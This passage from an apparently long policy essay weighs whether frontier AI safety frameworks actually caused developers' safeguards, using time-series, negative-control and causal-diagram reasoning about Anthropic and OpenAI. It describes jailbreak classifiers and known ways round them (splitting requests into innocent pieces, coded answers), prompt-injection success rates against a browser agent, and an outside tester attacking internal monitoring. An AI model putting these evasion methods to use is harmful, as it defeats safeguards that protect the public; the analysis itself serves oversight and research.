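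Of the two practices marked as new, staff responsibilities are a more substantial change than published thresholds. A company that publishes a framework with thresholds has thresholds by definition, and they change its conduct only if a decision depends on them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) that the first Preparedness Framework created a group to review safety reports and let the board overturn executives' decisions. In May 2024 OpenAI added a board committee to oversee major releases, according to its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Anthropic would presumably have no Responsible Scaling Officer without a framework, although someone there might well have done much of the same work under another title.

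### Testing the dates as a time series

Researchers often study a policy with an interrupted time series. They measure a practice many times before and after the policy begins, extend the earlier trend, and treat that extension as what would have happened otherwise. The usual equation is:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here t is the date, T is the date of the framework, and D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the jump at T, and d is the change in slope, so the estimated effect at a later date is c + d·(t − T). The estimate is valid only if the old trend would have continued without the framework and nothing else affected it at about the same time.

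METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has the closest thing to such a series for outside testing, a dated list of model evaluations. The list has one report from 2023, three from 2024, nine from 2025 and two from 2026. Only the 2023 report, on GPT-4 and Claude, predates September 2023, so the list cannot strictly show a trend before then, which would require at least two reports.

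The dates also show no sudden jump. After March 2023, METR's next listed report came in August 2024, almost eleven months after Anthropic published its policy. Its next report on a Claude model came in October 2024, more than a year after the policy. A framework could still have had a slow effect, if preparations took a year to produce a published test, but a slow effect is much easier to confuse with everything else that changed that year.

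Changes at METR also affect the count. Three of the nine reports in 2025 covered Chinese models and involved no cooperation from their developers, so they reflect METR's capacity more than any company's openness. The fall in 2026 is misleading because METR had taken on other kinds of work. It reviewed Anthropic's own reports on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Counting only model evaluations would show a decline in outside scrutiny in a year when METR examined parts of Anthropic that it had not previously reported on. The list also omits some early work, such as *ARC Evals new report* from August 2023, which presents a pilot study of self-replication using agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

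Comparing developers' adoption dates can sometimes strengthen a weak time series, but here it would mix two effects. If frameworks drove testing, each developer's testing should have expanded after its own framework appeared. However, testing may have led to frameworks at least as much as the reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked with ARC on testing by March 2023. The organisation that ran those tests then introduced the idea of frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two companies to publish them.

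Several other influences arrived together in 2023. Karnofsky recalls that the first policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation seemed roughly at their peak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun warning publicly about catastrophic risks a few months earlier, and the UK summit and a US executive order on AI followed shortly afterwards. Models were becoming more capable, and the companies' growing revenue gave them more to protect and more money for safety staff. The jump c in the equation would include the effects of all these changes.

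Some of these influences later moved in different directions, which makes their effects a little easier to separate. If developers had acted mainly because they feared strict regulation in 2023, we would expect their efforts to slacken as that fear faded. According to Karnofsky, the political prospects for strict regulation were much worse by 2026 than the trend of 2023 had suggested, yet Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is only weak evidence against the regulatory explanation, because narrower laws were on the way by then.

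Rising capability is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out, because the rise never reversed. One way to check a time series is to pretend that the policy began earlier than it did and see whether an "effect" still appears. Suppose OpenAI had adopted a framework in 2021. In 2019 the company had studied GPT-2 mainly for disinformation, bias and abuse online. By early 2023 it had added tests for weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, brought in more than 50 experts and submitted GPT-4 to a joint safety board. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a large effect from a framework that did not exist.

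## Which other motives produce the same safety practices?

OpenAI greatly expanded its safety testing between 2019 and early 2023 without a framework, so other motives can clearly produce such work. The main candidates are pressure from customers, fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, protection of trade secrets, competition for staff, leaders' own convictions, and the desire for good relations with governments. Each should produce a somewhat different set of practices, so it may be possible to tell them apart.

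### Customers, reputation and lawsuits

Businesses that buy AI have practical reasons to want a safe model. A bank does not want a chatbot that reveals customers' records or obeys instructions hidden in an email. A week after Anthropic published its first framework, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early business customers cared a lot that the model did not do anything unpredictable or make up facts. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), a manager at the software company Salesforce says its customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

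In several studies covered by the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), teams also became more eager to invest in other kinds of responsible AI work once customers showed concrete interest.

But customers probably care more about some safeguards than others. Kahn writes that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at tasks such as coding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites commentators who think business customers find it extremely hard to evaluate complex, fast-changing models with undisclosed training data.

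Customers who cannot judge a product tend to rely on the company's or the industry's reputation. When developers share a reputation, one that takes few precautions benefits from its competitors' higher standards, so each has less reason to take care. A developer gains most from precautions that the public will credit to it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that some companies have adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without dealing with the underlying harm. Talking about safety can also backfire. Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic's safety-first image with reassuring corporate buyers, but suggested that Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the company's problem.

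Lawsuits add a direct financial cost. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, and Kahn thinks that losing the case in court might have bankrupted it. Insurers could create a similar incentive by charging careful developers less, though they would first have to find out which developers are careful.

Legal and reputational pressure often arrive together, as they did over ChatGPT's teenage users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) reports that on September 16 OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom and said it was building a system to estimate users' ages, and that it launched parental controls on September 29. The controls,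 described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), let parents block the chatbot at certain hours and alert them if their child seems to be in acute distress.

OpenAI presents its ChatGPT parental controls as part of a continuing effort. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) links them to the lawsuit and to growing pressure after other reports of harm to heavy users. The dates fit that explanation well, although some of the work may have started earlier.

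### Trade secrets, convictions and governments

A developer would protect its model weights even if its models were harmless, because a thief could use or sell the weights without paying for the research. Anthropic's current policy addresses both safety and commercial concerns. It recommends precautions against weight theft for models that could help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic reserves the right to redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets and training methods.

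If developers improve security for commercial reasons, it should improve as models become more valuable and cover training methods as well as weights. If they are following a framework, security should jump when a model reaches a threshold, and it should focus on weights. Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic concentrated on weight theft and neglected routine security fits the framework explanation somewhat better. This evidence is not conclusive, because weights may also be the most valuable thing to steal, which would give a developer a commercial reason to focus on them.

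Leaders' convictions are the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. In early 2025 an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, asked Amodei to answer the cynic's view that Anthropic's mission was marketing. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gives two examples in response. Anthropic held back the first Claude shortly before ChatGPT appeared, which he thinks had real commercial consequences. It also paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years when the research had no commercial value. Amodei had good reason to choose flattering examples, but both decisions were costly, and the company made them without a published framework requiring it to.

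Governments can influence developers without passing laws. The effects of laws are a separate confounder. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its protections for teenagers. Amodei said that training Claude on a written set of principles lets Anthropic explain to Congress how it trained the model.

But officials do not always reward safety work. Kahn reports that by late 2025, senior officials in the Trump administration ranged from sceptical to hostile towards Anthropic's views on AI safety and regulation. A company that mainly wanted to please Washington would have had reason to do less safety work, or at least to talk about it less. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which counts against the idea that it was mainly trying to please officials.

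Other motives discourage safety practices. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recalls a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded on safety would have to behave like a profit maximizer. If they are right, some safeguards would have weakened over time without a framework. A framework that kept them in place would have had an effect, but a researcher looking for improvements would miss it.

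| Motive | Practices it should favour | Practices it should neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Reliability, privacy, resistance to manipulation | Protection of outsiders from rare catastrophes |
| Reputation | Visible measures soon after an incident | Quiet preparation for harm that has not happened |
| Liability | Measures against harms with identifiable victims | Protection against damage too large for the company to pay for |
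| Trade secrets | Security for weights and training methods | Filters on what a released model will answer |
| Competition for staff | Practices that researchers admire and can see from outside | Routine work that candidates never hear about |
| Leaders' convictions | Costly precautions before anyone asks for them | Risks the leaders do not worry about |
| Relations with governments | Tests and explanations that officials want | Measures that officials ignore or dislike |

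### Does competition for staff spread frameworks or reputations?

A developer that loses staff over safety can end up competing with them. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. They founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's leading competitors.

Employees' preferences may also change the companies they decline to join. In his November 2026 account, Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a responsible practice, and that rivals take an interest in such a practice when recruits tell them it drew them to Anthropic. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that people underestimate this influence because nobody coordinates it.

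Amodei does not say what X is, and the role of frameworks depends on the answer. If X is research into how models work, candidates are responding to a practice that no framework created. If X is a safeguard that Anthropic built sooner because of its policy, the framework deserves some credit, and its influence spilled over to competitors through reputation.

Companies may also copy the framework itself from a competitor. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. Even if they were following Anthropic rather than METR, they had copied a document, which may or may not have changed their safeguards.

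In Amodei's account, this is an effect of reputation. Only the part involving practices Anthropic would not have had without a framework can be attributed to frameworks. The account is also fairly weak evidence about competitors, because Amodei sees them from outside and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

### Drawing the causes as a diagram

A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, makes it easier to see what a researcher should adjust for. Leaders' conviction can lead to both the framework and the safety practice, so an arrow runs from conviction to each. The arrow from the framework to the practice represents the effect we want to estimate.

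Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that researchers should control for a common cause such as leaders' conviction, which they could do by comparing only companies whose leaders are equally worried. A framework written by worried leaders may still be useful, since they may need a written policy to get a large company to act.

Reputation can appear in two places in the diagram. A company already known for caution may be more likely both to write a framework and to build safeguards, so researchers should control for that earlier reputation as a confounder. But a published framework also gives the company a reputation to lose, and managers may keep the framework's promises to protect it. Reputation is then a mediator, a step through which the framework affects the practice. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for a mediator blocks the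 effect the researcher is trying to measure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a framework strengthens a safeguard by 10 points, 4 because staff follow the rule and 6 because managers fear public embarrassment if they break it. Suppose also that companies with frameworks would have scored 15 points higher anyway because their leaders are more worried. A researcher who controls for nothing finds a gap of 25 points. Controlling for how worried leaders are gives the correct 10. If the researcher also compares only companies with equally strong reputations today, the estimate falls to 4, which understates the framework's effect by leaving out the 6 points from fear of embarrassment.

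Measuring reputation before the framework appeared avoids this mistake. Conviction is harder to account for because nobody can measure how worried a chief executive really is.

### A test using work that no framework required

Epidemiologists can detect confounders they cannot measure by looking at an outcome that the suspected confounder can affect but the treatment cannot. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) calls this a negative control outcome and illustrates it with a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Those who had the vaccine were 18% less likely to go to hospital with flu, but also 17% less likely to go to hospital with an injury, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent. Vaccinated people probably took better care of their health. If this bias affected both outcomes equally, it would account for nearly all of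 the vaccine's apparent benefit.

For frameworks, the negative control is safety work that no framework required. If the other motives push equally on both kinds of work, then:

effect of the framework = growth in required work − growth in other safety work

If the safeguards a framework requires improved by 50 points on some scale and other safeguards improved by 40, the framework would account for the 10-point difference. If both improved by 50, it would account for none of the improvement.

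Shi and colleagues say a good control must be unaffected by the treatment, share the confounders, and be common enough to reveal a bias. Frameworks could easily break the first condition by affecting other safety work. Engineers who learn to build classifiers for biology can reuse the method elsewhere, so other safety work improves partly because of the framework, and the test understates the framework's effect. A framework could also take engineers away from other safety work, in which case the test overstates the effect.

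OpenAI's protections for teenagers are one possible control because they fall outside its Preparedness Framework, which deals with dangers on the scale of biological weapons and major cyberattacks. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, so it can clearly move fast without a framework. However, the case is a poor match for safeguards against biological weapons, because OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit over a named victim, whereas Anthropic applied its biological safeguards as a precaution.

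Measurements of defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent) are better documented. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the policy's October 2024 version, which tied stronger safeguards to weapons and autonomous research. Neither that version nor the July 2026 one has a threshold for prompt injection.

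Even so, Anthropic delayed the wide release of a product because of this risk. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a 2025 trial of an agent that works in a user's web browser. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic limited the trial to 1,000 users and wanted to bring the rate much closer to zero before a wider release.

The defences then improved quickly. By the general release in 2026, no attack in an evaluation from the pilot period succeeded against any of three newer models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* also reports results from a harder test that used stronger attacks by professional testers. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards of November 2025. With the 2026 safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude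 Fable 5.

Anthropic tested for a danger, restricted access and waited for better safeguards, although no threshold required it to. Those steps alone are therefore not evidence that a framework caused a delay. But customers have a much greater interest in an agent that will not delete their emails than in whether a stranger can misuse Claude to make a weapon. The commercial motive was probably stronger for the agent than for the biological classifiers, so subtracting the agent's improvement from the classifiers' improvement would underestimate the framework's effect.

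Cybersecurity is the closest match, because the danger there is also mostly to outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, only to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The same month it released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, which automatically blocked high-risk requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes this as a trial of safeguards for a broader release of models like Mythos. By October Anthropic had replaced its single level of access for approved security professionals with three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

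Biological safeguards were also improving. The Mythos Preview system card describes new classifiers that were harder to get around and covered more dangerous material, but it does not give a rate of improvement to compare with the cyber work. The evidence shows that Anthropic will restrict a valuable model and build filters for it even when its policy doesn't require it to, which makes it more plausible that the company would have done something similar for biology without a requirement.

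There are two reasons not to conclude that the policy was irrelevant. OpenAI's framework does cover cybersecurity, so Anthropic may have been responding to a competitor's standards. The cyber safeguards also closely resemble the ASL-3 ones, with classifiers for most users and exemptions for vetted professionals. If Anthropic developed that approach sooner because of its policy on biological weapons, that policy also deserves some credit for the cyber safeguards.

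## Did frameworks cause the stronger safeguards that began in 2025?

Anthropic's policy probably made its safeguards against biological weapons stronger. It is much less clear that the company would have had none without the policy, and OpenAI was running a similar filter before its framework required one. Anthropic's case is the best documented. The company published two long reports when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and Karnofsky has since described, as an insider, how the policy affected the work.

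### What the tests could not rule out

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for Anthropic to release it under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. But it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that release to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if nobody had shown that it needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them.

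Claude Opus 4, the next top model, clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. This evidence did not prove that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice. Anthropic said that it was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3 and might move it back to ASL-2 if it did not. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time under ASL-2.

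Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases may have mattered more than the threshold. It required the new safeguards unless staff could show that Opus 4 was well short of the threshold, and they could not. According to Karnofsky, the company still lacked compelling evidence in February 2026 that the risk was high, so a developer that waited for such evidence would have gone at least nine months without the safeguards. But Anthropic might have acted on its doubts without a written rule, since it had chosen to prepare the safeguards before any rule applied.

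### How the classifiers work and what they cost

The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, while accepting that a stricter reading is possible. Anthropic worried most about a novice finding a universal jailbreak online (a prompting trick that works on most questions in a field) and using it to get help over weeks or months. Such jailbreaks were easy to find and use when Anthropic made the commitment, so it had promised safeguards that it did not yet know how to build.

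Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the solution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Staff write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers for each category, and the researchers translate, rephrase and disguise these examples with known jailbreaks. They train two more language models on the resulting examples to act as classifiers.

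The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. A lower limit stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

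The published figures come from several versions of the system, so combining the best numbers from each would be a mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest version.

| Version | Test | Result | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Over 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by people | No attack answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model | About 44% of traffic | More than the next version |
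| Improved version, January 2025 | Automated attacks about chemical weapons | Blocked over 95%, against 14% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 23.7% |
| Version of January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours of attacks by people | No attack answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model | 0.05% of traffic | A fortieth of the cost of the team's own intermediate design |

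The system that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 is not in the table. It initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic described the computing it required as moderate. Some of the evidence for its robustness came from a public challenge on an earlier version, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question but only four did so on all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers might be weaker because they were smaller and tuned to refuse less. In automated tests, the version it was preparing to release blocked either the prompt or the answer for 99.7% of 10,000 disguised harmful biology prompts.

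Some of the burden fell on legitimate biologists. Anthropic tested a quick way to retrain the classifiers against newly found attacks. This cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the share of advanced science questions wrongly blocked in a test set from 17.9% to 21.5%. In 2026, Anthropic judged the overall cost of ASL-3 to the company to be reasonable.

The later improvements are weaker evidence of a framework effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could beat the older classifiers by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or by having Claude answer in coded language. Their new classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes these attacks harder. They also added a first check that needs very little extra computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. Fixing the security holes served the policy,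 but any business would want lower costs and fewer refusals.

### Slowing down a thief

ASL-3 also covers theft of the model weights. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, the most unusual of which was a limit on outgoing network traffic from the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief who has broken in still needs time to copy them out. To illustrate with invented figures, copying one terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them.

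The policy had less influence on other parts of the security package. One control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic discussed this control publicly in July 2023, two months before it published its first policy, so the idea cannot have come from the policy. Many of the remaining controls were standard practice at security-conscious companies.

The staffing figure looks more like the result of a target. The standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and at activation the share was 5.2%. A company that hires to meet a target often ends up just above it. But this is only one figure, and it includes "security-adjacent" roles, so the company had some discretion over whom to count.

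### Karnofsky's account

The most direct evidence about the counterfactual is Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. He says researchers took up the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to solve the problem. But he says much of the policy's effect came later, when many departments had to cooperate to make the classifiers work in practice.

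Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that run Claude, then keep them fast, cheap to run and up to date. Staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Other companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the policy gave them a single public goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Without this, he thinks, only some teams would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

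Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic also completes other projects that need many departments. He credits the policy here because resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics is an odd priority for a business.

If he is right, the policy mainly affected how well the safeguard worked, since a company could publish excellent research on classifiers and still leave gaps in its products.

Karnofsky's view of the policy's effect on security is mixed. He thinks it led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good, and to put far more work into limiting outgoing traffic, which he considers a reasonable bet. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from technically skilled employees with authorised access to them, though Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 to exclude such insiders. Karnofsky thinks the company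 would probably have met the easier reading without the traffic limits, in which case the policy led to work that compliance did not require.

He is also quite unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it received. The researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and moderate protection on many topics might be better than strong protection on a few. A framework can have a large effect on a safeguard even when the work is a poor use of the safety team's time.

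### Testing his claim

The timing is consistent with the policy having led to the classifiers, since the policy came first, as it would have to. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, ran a bug bounty on a prototype of the classifiers in 2024 and published the research on them in January 2025. But Claude was also getting better at biology throughout that period, which could explain the classifiers too.

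In a footnote to the January paper, Sharma and colleagues describe the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. They wrote this more than a year before Karnofsky's account, so they were not helping him defend the 2026 rewrite. But the footnote adds only a little to his testimony, because a company that wanted credit for its policy would have been happy to include it whether or not the policy had prompted the work. The May 2025 safeguards report adds even less, because Karnofsky worked on it himself.

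Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time, so leaders' convictions, commercial pressure and the law were the same for both. Only Opus 4, which might have reached the threshold, got ASL-3 safeguards. This shows that Anthropic matched the safeguards to its assessment of each model, but the written policy may not have been necessary. A careful company without one might also have reserved an expensive filter for its most dangerous model.

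Karnofsky's description of preparations for ASL-4, the next level up, is more direct evidence about motive. The old policy implied that ASL-4 would require protection against state-backed attackers. He says the preparations had none of the urgency of the ASL-3 work, because the new goals were abstract and nobody saw a realistic way to meet them. The dangers were greater and the leaders' convictions had presumably not weakened, so an achievable public target explains the earlier effort better than conviction alone. Still, people who care deeply about a problem can lose momentum when they see no solution.

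Karnofsky used the classifiers as proof that public goals can drive safety work, and such goals are central to the new policy he led, so he had a reason to overstate the effect. But he also said that the security work was unbalanced and that the classifiers may not have been worth the effort, which someone who only wanted to promote the idea would be unlikely to volunteer. These criticisms make his account only a little more believable, because they also helped to justify rewriting the policy.

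### Did OpenAI's threshold trigger its filter?

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, became the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the "High" designation as a precaution because its previous models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together cross it.

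The agent's filter has two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. The first stage caught 96% of biology-related material in testing. The second stage caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

However, OpenAI already had a filter like this. In April 2025 it had released the models o3 and o4-mini, which its Safety Advisory Group placed below High in every category. *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, from the civil-society project CADE, describes a monitor on both models that blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, although the tests did not account for users who rephrase a blocked question. A month before the agent's release, OpenAI confirmed in *Preparing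 for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that early versions of its whole protection plan were running on models below the threshold, including o3.

The agent was not much more dangerous than o3 either. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary, notes that the two performed similarly on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The High designation therefore mostly put a label on a safeguard that OpenAI already had.

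The label still had consequences. OpenAI could defend releasing o3 by arguing that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. According to the same commentary, its case for releasing the agent was the first to rest on safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to find those safeguards sufficient before launch. Removing the filter from the agent would have breached the company's requirements for High models, whereas removing it from o3 would not have. In August OpenAI gave the same designation to gpt-5-thinking, again as a precaution.

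The early filter doesn't prove that the framework had no effect, either. OpenAI expected its models to reach High and was preparing for that. The system card describes the agent's safeguards as building on more than a year of work, so that work began in mid-2024 or earlier, possibly after the first Preparedness Framework of December 2023. A framework that works well should have its effect before a model reaches the threshold, so comparing safeguards just before and just after the designation would miss that effect.

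OpenAI also seems to have acted on more than the text of its framework. The framework's High threshold concerns novices, but biosecurity experts warned the company that its models might help other experts make known biological weapons. OpenAI added protections against this too before it launched the agent.

Google DeepMind sets alert levels below the capability thresholds in its framework, so that staff have time to respond before a model crosses one. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The date of the alert doesn't show whether it prompted new work on safeguards or came when that work was already well under way.

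### Copying or a common cause?

Anthropic says some other companies have built biological classifiers similar to its own, and counts this among the successes of its policy. The order of public events seems to support that. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI warned that its coming models could pose a higher biological risk. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the two events together.

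But OpenAI's monitor was already running on o3 in April, so Anthropic's activation in May cannot have prompted it. OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's January paper, but OpenAI's biological safety work had begun by mid-2024. If Anthropic did influence OpenAI's decision to start, it probably did so through its original policy or through contact between the two companies' staff.

A common cause fits the dates at least as well as copying does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were both improving at biology, and both companies consulted the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about the threat. Similar designs are not strong evidence of copying either. Anthropic's 2026 system sends only suspicious exchanges to its more expensive classifier, much as OpenAI's had done with biology-related material since 2025, but running a cheap check first is an obvious way to save money. The common cause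 might also include the idea of having a framework, which both companies had adopted by the end of 2023. In that case, frameworks would collectively deserve credit even if neither company copied the other's filter.

OpenAI's early filter is evidence that Anthropic would have had some classifiers even without its policy. A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much this evidence should change a reader's view. Suppose the reader starts by thinking three outcomes at Anthropic without the policy are equally likely. The probability that Karnofsky would credit the policy is 0.9 if it made a difference and 0.5 if it did not. The probability that OpenAI would build a similar filter before its framework required one is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three rows in turn.

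| Anthropic's classifiers without the policy | At the start | After Karnofsky's statement | After OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong and equally early | 33% | 22% | 32% |
| Weaker or later | 33% | 39% | 48% |
| Absent through 2025 | 33% | 39% | 19% |

We can use OpenAI's filter to distinguish between the last two rows, because it suggests that other pressures were pushing developers towards such safeguards. Karnofsky's statement doesn't help, because he would say much the same whichever row were true.

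A research plan from before September 2023 that already included these filters would sharply raise the estimate in the first row. So would a statement from the classifier team that it had always meant to do the work. Equally strong filters on a topic outside the policy would also count, but only if Anthropic had built them before the biological ones.

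## Which delayed or restricted releases can be credited to frameworks?

The delays of 2025 and 2026 don't clearly show whether frameworks affected developers' decisions. For two of them, both at Anthropic, nothing indicates that the company's policy required the delay. A clear case might be the best evidence of a framework's effect, because a company that holds back a finished model or stops a training run gives up revenue or some of its lead over competitors, whereas it can build classifiers gradually, without any single painful decision.

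The length of a delay is also hard to measure, because companies rarely publish the date when they would otherwise have acted. The table gives the time that a model or training run was on hold, which is roughly the longest delay that a framework rule could have caused.

| Case | What the company held back | Time on hold | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Nine weeks, until a similar model went on sale | No restriction on access |
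| OpenAI's Astra | Some training and internal use, then release | Two weeks for some training, at least 25 days for release | Safeguards during development and before release at the "Critical" level |
| Anthropic's next model | The start of training | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | Nothing that Anthropic cited |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Publication of the weights | About three weeks in mid-2025 | Safeguards before release at the "High" level |

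### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review. On April 7 it announced the model but offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

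Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its policy did not require the restriction, and the rest of the card supports this. Anthropic assessed four dangers under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research. Hackers using the model were not among them. Anthropic judged the overall catastrophic risk to be low, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to sell the model in April with its biological classifiers switched on.

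The footnote deserves more weight than most company statements about frameworks, because Anthropic tends to credit its policy and here it declined to. It may have declined because calling the restriction a requirement would have meant explaining later why a similar model could go on sale. But anyone can check that the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

A shortage of computing power could also explain the restricted release in April. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that when the public version arrived in June, many subscribers could use it at no extra charge for only two weeks. After that they needed credits until Anthropic could make it a standard feature again. If capacity was short in June, it was probably short in April too. The article also mentions preparations for a possible stock market listing, and presenting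 a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. However, neither explanation accounts for why Anthropic confined its partners to cybersecurity. A company that was only short of computing power would have raised the price or started a waiting list.

Anthropic launched the public version, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Classifiers screen each request, and Anthropic said the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some of them instead. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The ban on distillation protects Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public. The several hundred organisations that already had access received Mythos 5, a version without the full set of precautions.

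Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months. Anthropic may have built good safeguards quickly, or it may have become willing to accept more risk. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold and so had never stated in advance what safeguards would be good enough. A framework rule could have helped them tell, even though Anthropic held the model back without one.

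The policy therefore gets no direct credit for the nine weeks. It may even have shortened them, if experience with the biological classifiers helped Anthropic finish the cyber ones sooner.

### Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face

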